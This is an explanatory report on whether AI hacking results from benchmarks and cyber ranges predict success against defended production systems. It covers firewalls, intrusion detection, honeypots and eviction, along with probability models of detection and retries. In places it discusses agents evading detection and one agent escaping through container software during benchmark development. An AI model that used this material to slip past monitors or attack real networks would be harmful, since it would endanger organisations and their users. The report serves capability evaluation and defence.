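# Do AI hacking results from the laboratory hold against defended production systems?

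## How AI hacking is tested and what protects a live system

An AI hacking test measures how well a language model can break into computer systems. The model works as an agent, running tools and commands in a loop to pursue a goal. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests in laboratory environments, which are closed copies of software or networks where an attack harms nobody. A production system is a live system that serves real users or a real organisation, such as a shop's website or a hospital's internal network. Its owner usually protects it with filters, alarms and staff who respond to intrusions. Most laboratory environments have few or none of these defences, so a laboratory success rate doesn't show how often the same agent would succeed against a defended production system.

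### What an agent does in a test

The agent starts with a goal and a computer to work from, often with common security tools already installed. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a typical run, the agent first checks what the target is running, then looks for a weakness and tries to exploit it. If the attempt fails, the agent looks for another weakness.

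The weakness is usually a vulnerability, which CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue such flaws. It gives each one a unique identifier, a CVE ID, and practitioners often call the catalogued flaw itself "a CVE". An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability, for instance to make a server run a command of the attacker's choosing. Once the software's maker publishes a fix, only systems that have not installed it remain vulnerable. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Many tests deliberately run old software with a known CVE, which guarantees a way in that a production system may not have.

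The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a hacking puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used such puzzles (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Scoring is easy because a program only has to check whether the agent's answer matches the flag. The format comes from human competitions, so testers also get a human baseline. But competitors publish their solutions, and a model may have seen them in training. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) distinguishes two types of CTF. Jeopardy-style CTFs are independent puzzles in fields such as cryptography or web security. In attack-and-defence CTFs, each team protects its own vulnerable services while attacking those of its opponents.

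A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can attempt a full multi-step attack. According to Ghanem, a range differs from a CTF mainly in its layout. A CTF has at most a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated software environments) on a flat network, where each can reach all the others. A range has firewalls between machines and a mix of operating systems. It also spreads information across machines, so a document on one may contain the clue to another, and the agent has to explore, backtrack and reuse what it has learned. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

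Test results also depend on where the attack begins. In an assumed-compromise test, the attacker starts with a foothold, meaning a first point of access inside the target network. Ghanem explained that AISI designed its ranges this way because attackers have many ways to get initial access and AISI wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards. That is sensible to measure, but the resulting success rate assumes a break-in that the agent did not have to perform.

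### How testers score success

A flag shows whether an attack succeeded but doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came. Testers therefore also divide an attack into steps and count how many the agent completes. The two scores can differ widely for the same runs. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts by Anthropic's model on The Last Ones. The model completed the whole attack in three of the ten attempts (30%), but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Other tests count hosts taken, meaning the individual machines the agent gains control of. This suits a network with no single end goal, but it counts a spare laptop the same as the server that manages everyone's passwords.

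Benchmarks with many tasks often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 30%, this gives 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven also has a 30% success rate per attempt, but its pass@10 is still 30%. Readers cannot tell these two agents apart from the per-attempt rate alone, and if they see only a pass@10 of 97%, they may not realise that most single attempts fail.

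A failed attempt also has little consequence in a laboratory, but against a live organisation it can set off an alarm. A pass@10 score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a solved task may include up to nine failures that nobody acted on.

### What stands in the way on a live system

Requests to a website often pass first through a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that blocks requests that look like attacks. According to TechTarget's *What is a web application firewall (WAF)?*, organisations often place the filter on a reverse proxy, an intermediary server in front of the website. The WAF checks each request against a set of rules. According to *Web Application Firewall*, a reference page from the web-security foundation OWASP, the rules cover common attacks such as SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a form field, and cross-site scripting,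 which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. OWASP adds that fitting the rules to an application can take significant effort, and that someone has to maintain them as the application changes. Two organisations with the same WAF product may therefore have quite different protection.

Rate limiting protects the login itself by capping how many requests a client may make in a given time. The US standards agency NIST requires services that follow its identity guidelines to limit failed login attempts. Under CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of another NIST requirement, a system can respond to too many failed attempts by locking the account, delaying the next login prompt or notifying an administrator. Lockouts are mostly temporary because an attacker could otherwise shut out legitimate users by typing wrong passwords.

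As the request travels, an intrusion detection system (IDS) may be monitoring it. This software raises alerts about network traffic or activity on machines but does not block anything. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop what it detects. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) distinguishes network-based systems, which organisations usually install at the boundary between networks, from host-based systems, which monitor a single machine's logs, running programs and file changes. Ordinary customers do not notice any of these defences.

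Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to get a foothold on an employee's laptop. The WAF doesn't help here, since it filters only traffic to the website. The laptop probably runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what happens on an endpoint (an individual device such as a laptop or server). According to *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* by the security vendor Sophos, EDR also lets a security team cut off a compromised device before the attack spreads. If the intruder tries to reach other machines, internal firewalls may refuse the connection, and a network-based IDS may flag the traffic.

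Some of the machines an intruder finds may be honeypots, which are decoy machines or services used only to reveal whoever interacts with them. NIST's *honeypot* entry adds that a honeypot should look attractive to intruders. IEEE's *Honey Pot (computing)* gives the example of a decoy database server in a part of the network where legitimate users have no reason to query one. Any traffic to it is therefore suspicious and triggers an alert to the security staff.

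In larger organisations those staff work in a security operations centre (SOC). They read alerts, work out which ones matter, and act. A person or program that does this during an attack is an active defender. The strongest response is eviction, which means removing the intruder from the network. *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defences by the US research organisation MITRE, gives examples such as ending active sessions, revoking credentials, locking accounts and shutting machines down. Eviction takes planning, and *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has built a tool to help staff with it.

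For the question of transfer, a defence's product category matters less than what it does to the attacker:

| Effect | Typical defences | What changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Block | WAF, firewall, removed permission, installed fix | The action fails |
| Slow | Rate limiting, temporary lockout | The same action takes longer |
| Reveal | IDS, endpoint detection, honeypot | The action may work, but the defender can learn of it |
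| Mislead | Honeypot | Effort goes into a worthless target |
| Evict | Security staff, automated response | Access already won is lost |

This sorting resembles MITRE's, which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces with the headings harden, isolate, detect, deceive and evict. MITRE has no separate heading for slowing an attacker, but its definition of hardening, which is raising "the opportunity cost of computer network exploitation", is close. Preventive controls, such as a firewall rule or a removed permission, stop an action whether or not anyone is watching. Defences that only reveal an attacker depend on someone to respond, so an IDS does not hinder the agent in a laboratory where nobody reads the alerts, however good its detection is.

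### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is how well a laboratory result predicts the result on production systems. People who argue about it often have different predictions in mind.

On the strictest prediction, an agent that completes 30% of its attacks in the laboratory would also complete about 30% against comparable production systems. There is reason to doubt this, because scores drop even from one laboratory format to another. The models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested in 2025 reached about 70% on questions of security knowledge but only 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests.

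A weaker prediction is that models will rank in the same order against real systems as they do in the laboratory. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved a range with stronger security controls in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The prediction holds if the Astra models would also outperform Sol against a real company, even if their success rates there were different.

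Finally, the improvement over time in laboratory results may carry over, meaning that attacks on production systems would become more successful at a similar pace. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version.

Laboratory tests can rank models correctly without predicting their success rates against real defences. Suppose that one model succeeds in 80% of laboratory attacks and another in 40%, and that real defences cut both rates to a tenth. The rates would fall to 8% and 4%, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could change if the better model also set off more alarms, because defenders would then stop more of its attacks. Trends may also fail to transfer, because a model can improve at one skill and not at another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular,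 compared two OpenAI models. The newer one scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were nearly level on evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%. If success against a monitored network depends mainly on staying unnoticed, the exploitation scores overstate how much better the newer model would do there.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI researchers have cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

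### Why the answer matters

AI companies make release decisions that depend on whether laboratory results hold against defended production systems. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can, without human help, find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. However, the evidence on whether a model meets this definition comes largely from tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that evaluations and expert assessments of its model Astra could not rule out this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

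By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra also did much better than its predecessor. Experts also watched it turn previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks. These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack software products. But an organisation that uses the same browser also has alarms and staff, and the tests OpenAI described provide little evidence about those. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently covers targets of quite different difficulty.

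A company that underestimates a model's real-world hacking ability from laboratory results may release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, while one that overestimates it withholds a tool that defenders could use to find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

People who defend networks face the same uncertainty with less information. After its April test, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the test ranges lacked active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range that AI models cracked in December was better protected but still had no security operations centre (SOC) and no human or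 AI incident response. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless argues that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though none of the weaknesses involved were new. A weakly defended laboratory network may already resemble the network of an organisation with unpatched servers and nobody reading its alerts. An organisation with basic protections in place needs to know how well its other defences work against an AI agent, and for how long.

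## What published test environments include and leave out

Public benchmarks show outsiders much of what a laboratory environment contains, because their designers publish the set-up along with the scores. Most run the target in containers and use a program to check whether the attack worked. The designers take great care to make the vulnerabilities realistic but describe almost no defences around them.

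### Five benchmarks and their defences

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The agent works in a container running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools, and reaches the task's server over a small network of containers. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same setup for 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition.

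Two other benchmarks use real applications instead of puzzles. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 40 critical CVEs in web applications, including WordPress plugins, shop software and a mail server. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws. Organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw.

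*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower skill on a larger scale, using 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program. The agent does not have to cross a network, so the test has no place for a firewall or a honeypot. A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), also tests whether agents can find and repair flaws.

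The table lists what each team mentions when describing its environment. "Not stated" means the team didn't mention the feature. It may still have been present, although a set of containers has none of these features unless someone adds them.

| Feature | Cybench | NYU CTF Bench | CVE-Bench | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF | In one task, as the puzzle | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |
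| IDS | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |
| Honeypots | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |
| Rate limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but a rule forbids password guessing | Not stated | No network target |
| Benign hosts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |
| Background traffic | Not stated | Not stated | A simulated victim in some tasks | Not stated | No network target |
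| Network faults | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |
| Active defenders | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No network target |

The Cybench exception is a task called "Frog WAF". The fastest human team took five and a half hours to solve it, and none of the eight models that Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested succeeded. The puzzle is the filter itself, so the task is weak evidence of how a web application firewall (WAF) affects attacks on other targets. *PACEbench* (2025), by contrast, places production-grade WAFs in front of vulnerable applications.

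Cross-site scripting only works if a visitor's browser runs the planted code, so Zhu and colleagues simulated a victim in CVE-Bench. They also told agents not to guess passwords by brute force, and set random passwords to discourage it. On a live login page, rate limiting would discourage such guessing.

Some tasks include protections inside the target program. Shao and colleagues note that the difficulty of their exploitation tasks depends partly on measures such as address randomisation, which makes a program's memory layout hard to predict. These measures help prevent attacks but don't alert anyone to them.

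In one CVE-Bench run, a team of agents attacked a billing system, and nothing reacted to the attack. The agents tried 12 hand-written SQL injections, which all failed, then went back to an automated tool and copied the whole database. The benchmark counted the run as a success. On a live site, the same traffic might have run into a web application firewall or prompted a call to the security staff.

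### Every target has a way in

The designers also make sure that an attack is possible. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task and checked automatically that it produced the flag. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and kept the 200 they had validated. Zhu and colleagues considered only free, open-source web applications and dropped any CVE they could not reproduce. *AutoPenBench* (2024), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check an organisation's security), consists of 33 vulnerable containers.

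A score on one of these benchmarks is therefore the success rate on targets where a working attack is known to exist.

CyberGym allows a rough comparison between code known to contain a flaw and code with no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on code that contained a known flaw, without describing the flaw, and the agent triggered it in 3.5% of cases. They then ran GPT-4.1 on the latest versions of 431 projects, where nobody had identified a flaw beforehand. It found seven confirmed zero-days across 1,748 programs, or about 0.4 per hundred programs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts a particular known flaw and the second counts any new one. Google's automated testing service had also been checking these projects for years. Still, a lower rate is what one would expect when the code isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw.

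GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the CyberGym benchmark and in the open-ended search, where it found 22 zero-days. Neither setting had a defender. Wang and colleagues concluded that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but two models ranking in the same order on both tests is weak evidence for that, and it only concerns finding flaws in software.

A target can also be easier than its designers intended. In CVE-Bench, the agent AutoGPT did better over five attempts without a description of the vulnerability than with one. Zhu and colleagues found from the logs that it had come across easier flaws than the ones they had selected. In a payroll application, for instance, the login form was vulnerable.

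Test environments often give agents helpful information. Cybench tasks may include copies of the server's files, and BountyBench supplies the full source code and, where needed, user logins. Someone attacking a company's private software would often lack these.

### Why designers leave defences out

The designers say much more about why they included things than about why they left out defences. But adding them would be awkward given the designers' stated aims.

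Benchmark designers need to know that a task is solvable, because otherwise they can't tell a weak agent from a broken task. Zhang, Perry and colleagues found that many public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges cannot be built or solved as published. If a web application firewall blocked the reference solution, an agent's failure would not show that the agent was weak. The designers could write a solution that works despite the firewall, but they would have to check it again whenever the firewall's rules changed.

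Benchmark designers also want every model to face the same test. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues cite isolation and reproducibility as advantages of containers. Human defenders get tired, learn from earlier attacks and may differ in skill, so two models could receive different scores for the same behaviour. Tests can be inconsistent even without defenders, so Zhang, Ji and colleagues ran each of BountyBench's automated health checks several times and repaired or removed the unreliable ones. Random network faults would make such checks even less reliable.

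Each added component can also give an agent an unintended shortcut. During Cybench's development, one agent entered the target server through the container software, and another recovered a flag from cached data. Zhang, Perry and colleagues reviewed the runs, found these problems and fixed them.

Automatic grading is another reason to leave out defenses. A program can check a flag instantly, but scoring a defended test means deciding which alerts count as getting caught and how soon someone would have acted on them. Grading is difficult even without defenses. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found validity problems in CVE-Bench's original evaluation design. Version 2.0 included fixes, and version 2.1 replaced one success criterion, file upload, with running code on the server.

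Test environments also take a lot of work to build. Zhu and colleagues typically needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up one vulnerable application and reproduce the attack. At that rate, 40 vulnerabilities would take 200 to 960 person-hours, not including time to configure defences. Ghanem suggested that realistic ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges were also a poor fit because they were designed to train people or test older kinds of AI. AISI decided to run its ranges on virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers, because containers made it hard to include Windows or realistic network monitoring.

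### Calls for defended tests

Ghanem already described the lack of monitoring as a serious limitation in February 2025. He said an agent's ability to avoid getting caught was "probably the first thing" he would check when evaluating these risks. He also pointed out that CTFs leave out much of the tedious exploration a real attack requires, because human players would find it boring. He thinks testers could learn a lot about how models behave from this exploration.

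A month later, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made a similar criticism in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They found that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in), and argued that tests should simulate a target's security controls and include constraints such as adversarial defences.

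Rodriguez and colleagues included some challenges on evading detection in their own set of 50. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40% of attempts on operational security, which covers avoiding discovery and attribution, but in only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggested that the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In Irregular's results, which came from different tests, Astra did better at exploitation than at evading detection, so an exploitation score is evidently a poor guide to how well a model evades detection.

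By 2026, a more practical problem was that models were solving the undefended tests. The US research organisation RAND had earlier studied whether AI helped people with hacking challenges. Participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

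The retest used newer models and had them run commands themselves instead of advising a person, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The distinction hardly matters to someone with an unpatched server. Sperisen and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that novices could exploit many such systems very soon, if not already.

They concluded that CTFs may be close to saturation, meaning that models solve nearly everything and can no longer be told apart by their scores. They argued that future tests likely need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledged that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also noted that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone leaves out.

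### When an undefended test gives an upper bound

Leaving defences out on purpose can be reasonable. If defences can only make an attack harder, the success rate without them is an upper bound on the success rate with them. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want this cautious estimate because it doesn't require guessing what protection victims will have, and some will have very little.

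Leaving defenses out of a test matters least when the model scores low. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges in the Google DeepMind study, and only one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Adding more firewalls would hardly have changed that conclusion.

However, a low score is an upper bound only if the testers got the model's best performance. On a 300-task sample of CyberGym, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning effort, so a tester who used only minimal reasoning would have set the bound at about a third of the higher score. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent programs. The four had similar success rates, but together they solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best one alone.

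The test must also include the entry points a real attacker would use. CVE-Bench covers eight kinds of successful attack, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss others. For example, it has no employees to deceive with a phishing email. A production system has more defences than the laboratory copy, but it also has more people, machines and forgotten accounts, and an agent that fails in the laboratory might get in through one of those. Security products can also be entry points, because they are software with vulnerabilities of their own. Rodriguez and colleagues' examples of zero-day attacks include one from 2024 on FortiGate, a firewall product.

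A high test score is still a valid upper bound on success against defended systems, but it rules out very little. In March 2025, the best agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests exploited at most a quarter of the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench. By February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version of the benchmark. With an upper bound of 90%, the success rate against defended systems could be 80% or 1%. The score is a good reason for caution about releasing the model, but a company cannot use it to estimate how much protection its own defences provide.

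## How missing defences could change a success rate

Arithmetic can show how far a laboratory success rate might fall if testers added the missing defences. These examples use hypothetical eviction and detection rates, not estimates for any real network, to show how much each assumption matters.

### Detection adds up over a long attack

Suppose an attack takes *n* steps, and at each step there is a chance *d* that the defenders notice the intruder and evict it. If the steps are independent, the chance of lasting through all of them is

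(1 − *d*)^*n*

The last column of the table is Claude Mythos Preview's 30% success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's undefended 32-step range, multiplied by the chance that the agent lasts 32 steps without being evicted. The calculation assumes that the defenders affect the agent only by evicting it.

| Chance of eviction per step | Chance of lasting 32 steps | Full-attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
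| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 85% | 26% |
| 1% | 72.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

How staff respond to an alert can matter more than the alert itself. If an intrusion detection system raises an alert at 5% of steps and staff evict the intruder every time, the agent has a 19% chance of avoiding eviction. If only one alert in ten leads to eviction, the chance of eviction falls to 0.5% per step and the agent has an 85% chance of avoiding it.

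The result also depends on what counts as a step. A step on a range can take many commands, and each command may give defenders a chance to notice the agent. With ten commands per step and a 0.5% chance of eviction per command, the agent would last through all 320 commands 20% of the time.

An agent may do damage before it is evicted. With a 5% chance of eviction at each step, an agent that made no mistakes would still complete about 15 of the 32 steps on average. If it could reach valuable data by step 12, a low rate of full takeovers would not mean the data was safe.

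*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an attack using time instead of steps. The chance that one attack gets past every defence undetected is e^(−λτ*n*), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders, τ is the time the attacker needs for each defence and *n* is the number of defences. With λτ at 0.05 and 32 defences, the chance is 20%. If the attacker works twice as fast, it rises to 45%. If defenders also detect intruders twice as fast, it returns to 20%. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, since network scans are already automatic and phishing has to wait for a person to respond. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

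### Retries stop being free

At a 30% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success only if failures have no consequences. On a live network, a failure may end the campaign, because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. Suppose that half of all failures do this. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of a failure that allows another try, and a 35% chance of a failure that ends everything. Over ten attempts, the chance of success is

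0.30 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁹) ≈ 46%

The success rate already reaches 44% with three attempts, and further attempts hardly raise it because few campaigns last long enough to use them. If only one failure in ten ended the campaign, the rate would reach 80% with ten attempts, and if every failure did, it would stay at 30%.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of environment. Attackers can reset or copy a "non-stateful" environment, such as a program on their own computer, and try again as often as they like. A "stateful" environment retains the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several failed attempts. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt in a stateful environment, so the relevant score is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

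Scoring only one attempt is probably too strict for many live networks, since an evicted attacker can come back another day, but pass@10 is too generous. Pass@10 is still reasonable for work that attackers can do privately, such as searching open-source software for flaws.

### Rate limits and faults

A rate limit may only slow an attack down, but this gives defenders more time to notice it. Sending 20,000 requests takes about 7 minutes at 50 a second and 5.6 hours at one a second. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing the attack each hour, the slower rate raises the risk of discovery from about 1% to 44%. This assumes that fast and slow traffic are equally noticeable, which understates the risk for the fast attack, because 50 requests a second from one client would stand out more.

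A rate limit can be almost as effective as a block when the attacker has a deadline. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a one-time code that a service sends to a user's phone must have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. If the service allowed one guess a second, an attacker could try 600 of the million possible six-digit codes before the code expired, a 0.06% chance of success. NIST's cap on failed logins also covers these codes, and issuing a new code does not reset the count.

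Live networks also have faults, which use up some of an agent's limited steps. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, gave agents ordinary office tasks, such as booking meetings, and disrupted 15–20% of their tool calls with timeouts, rate limits and incomplete data. Each fault led to an average of 1.2 extra calls for the simpler of two agent designs and 1.8 for the more complex one, and their success rates fell by 7.5% and 10%. If one call in five failed and each failure added 1.2 calls, a job of 100 calls would take about 124. An agent near its limit might then run out of steps, and the extra calls would give an intrusion detection system more activity to detect. But Gupta used older models and recorded only about 50 faults for each design, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

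Some faults also prevent an agent from determining whether its action worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts in which the server completes an action but the reply never arrives. The agent then has to use steps to check the result, or repeat an action that may already have worked.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that misleading error messages mostly led agents to give up early rather than waste steps. They tested five OpenAI models on everyday tool-use tasks in which a login had expired. The models recovered 82% of the time when the error message stated only the cause, but 45% of the time when it also told them to run a terminal command. They had no way to run the command, but could have logged in again with a tool they did have. GPT-6 Astra's recovery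 rate fell furthest, from 75% to 6%, and it made fewer than one tool call per trial on average.

Rate limits had a similar effect. After the message "Wait before retrying", the models recovered in only 6% of trials, even though the same call would have worked immediately. Naming the call to repeat in the message raised this to 88%.

Unclear error messages could lower success rates considerably by making an agent stop early, which hurts an attack more than wasting a few steps. But these agents were acting as assistants, and Astra often ended by asking the user to sign in. An agent instructed to keep attacking might not stop so readily.

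### Attackers can choose among many targets

A low success rate per target can still produce many victims. An agent that breaks into 1% of the organisations it attacks would have about 100 victims after attacking 10,000 organisations.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. In one example, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses without help from AI, the central estimates are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year and a technical success rate of about 10%. That would mean about 200 successful attacks a year. If defences halved the success rate but AI let each group make four times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks would double to about 400.

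These estimates are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues put the number of groups between 1 and 40 and the attempts per group between 75 and 500. They found little data on failed attacks, so they calculated one of their estimates of attempts by dividing known successes by the assumed 10% success rate. Without counts of failed attacks, there is also no real-world success rate to compare with the laboratory one.

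The cost of an attack determines how low a success rate criminals can accept. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the average gain has to exceed the cost across all attempts, including failures. Murray and colleagues assume that each attempt takes about five person-days, or roughly $600 of labour at the $30,000 annual salary they suggest for a Russian specialist. If 30% of successful attacks bring in a $100,000 ransom, each successful attack is worth $30,000 on average, and the criminals break even on labour at a success rate of 2%. If an agent did the same work for $20, the break-even rate would be about 0.07%. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 on a whole set of hacking challenges, though attacking a real network would probably cost more. Neither break-even rate accounts for other expenses, such as infrastructure and money laundering.

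Attackers also do better if they can pick out weak targets. Suppose an agent succeeds against 60% of poorly defended organisations and 1% of the others, and 5% of organisations are poorly defended. Its success rate would be about 4% against randomly chosen organisations, but 60% if the attacker could identify the poorly defended ones and target only those.

Attackers have difficulty identifying which targets are worth attacking. In one of Herley's examples, only one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must find visible features that are 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Herley argues that without such a filter, most people who could be profitable victims escape harm.

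This helps explain why many feasible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example of a bank account that an attacker could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding the dog's name for each of a million users would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that need effort for each victim from those that cost almost the same however many people they reach. Agents could make research on individual targets cheap, in which case today's low rate of targeted attacks would be a poor guide to the future.

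### Why a laboratory can understate real attackers

Missing defences make a laboratory target easier, but other features of a test, such as a limit on tokens, can make the attacker weaker than a real one. AISI capped attempts on its ranges at 100 million tokens. It found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit and expected more tokens to help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

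Attackers can also improve the agent itself. Wei and colleagues raised an agent's success rate on puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% over its starting level, with eight hours of GPU time costing less than $36. Letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked best, but this requires a target that allows retries. Further training on 33 of the agent's own successful runs also helped, and an attacker can do that before attacking the target.

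Laboratory agents usually work without human help, so a single obstacle can hide what an agent could have done afterwards. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was little evidence of its ability to attack the equipment. AISI reported that a later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. A criminal group with one competent specialist might have got the earlier version past the obstacle. In Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of full attack scenarios, models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. A human supervisor could help with both problems.

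Real networks can also give attackers ways in that a test may lack, such as stolen credentials and access left over from earlier incidents. Murray and colleagues cite a survey of ransomware victims with 100 to 250 employees, in which stolen credentials were the root cause of 30% of incidents and software vulnerabilities of 29%. A test with only software vulnerabilities therefore leaves out the slightly more common cause. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using access that another model had gained earlier. They warn that agents could do the same on real systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an incident.

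### When steps and attempts are not independent

The survival formula uses the same eviction chance at every step and on every network. Real networks differ, which makes the average chance of survival higher than the formula gives for the average eviction chance. Suppose half of all networks never evict anyone and the other half evict with a 10% chance per step. The average eviction chance is 5%, for which the formula gives 19% survival over 32 steps. But all the attacks on the first half survive and 3% of those on the second half do, so the average survival rate is 52%.

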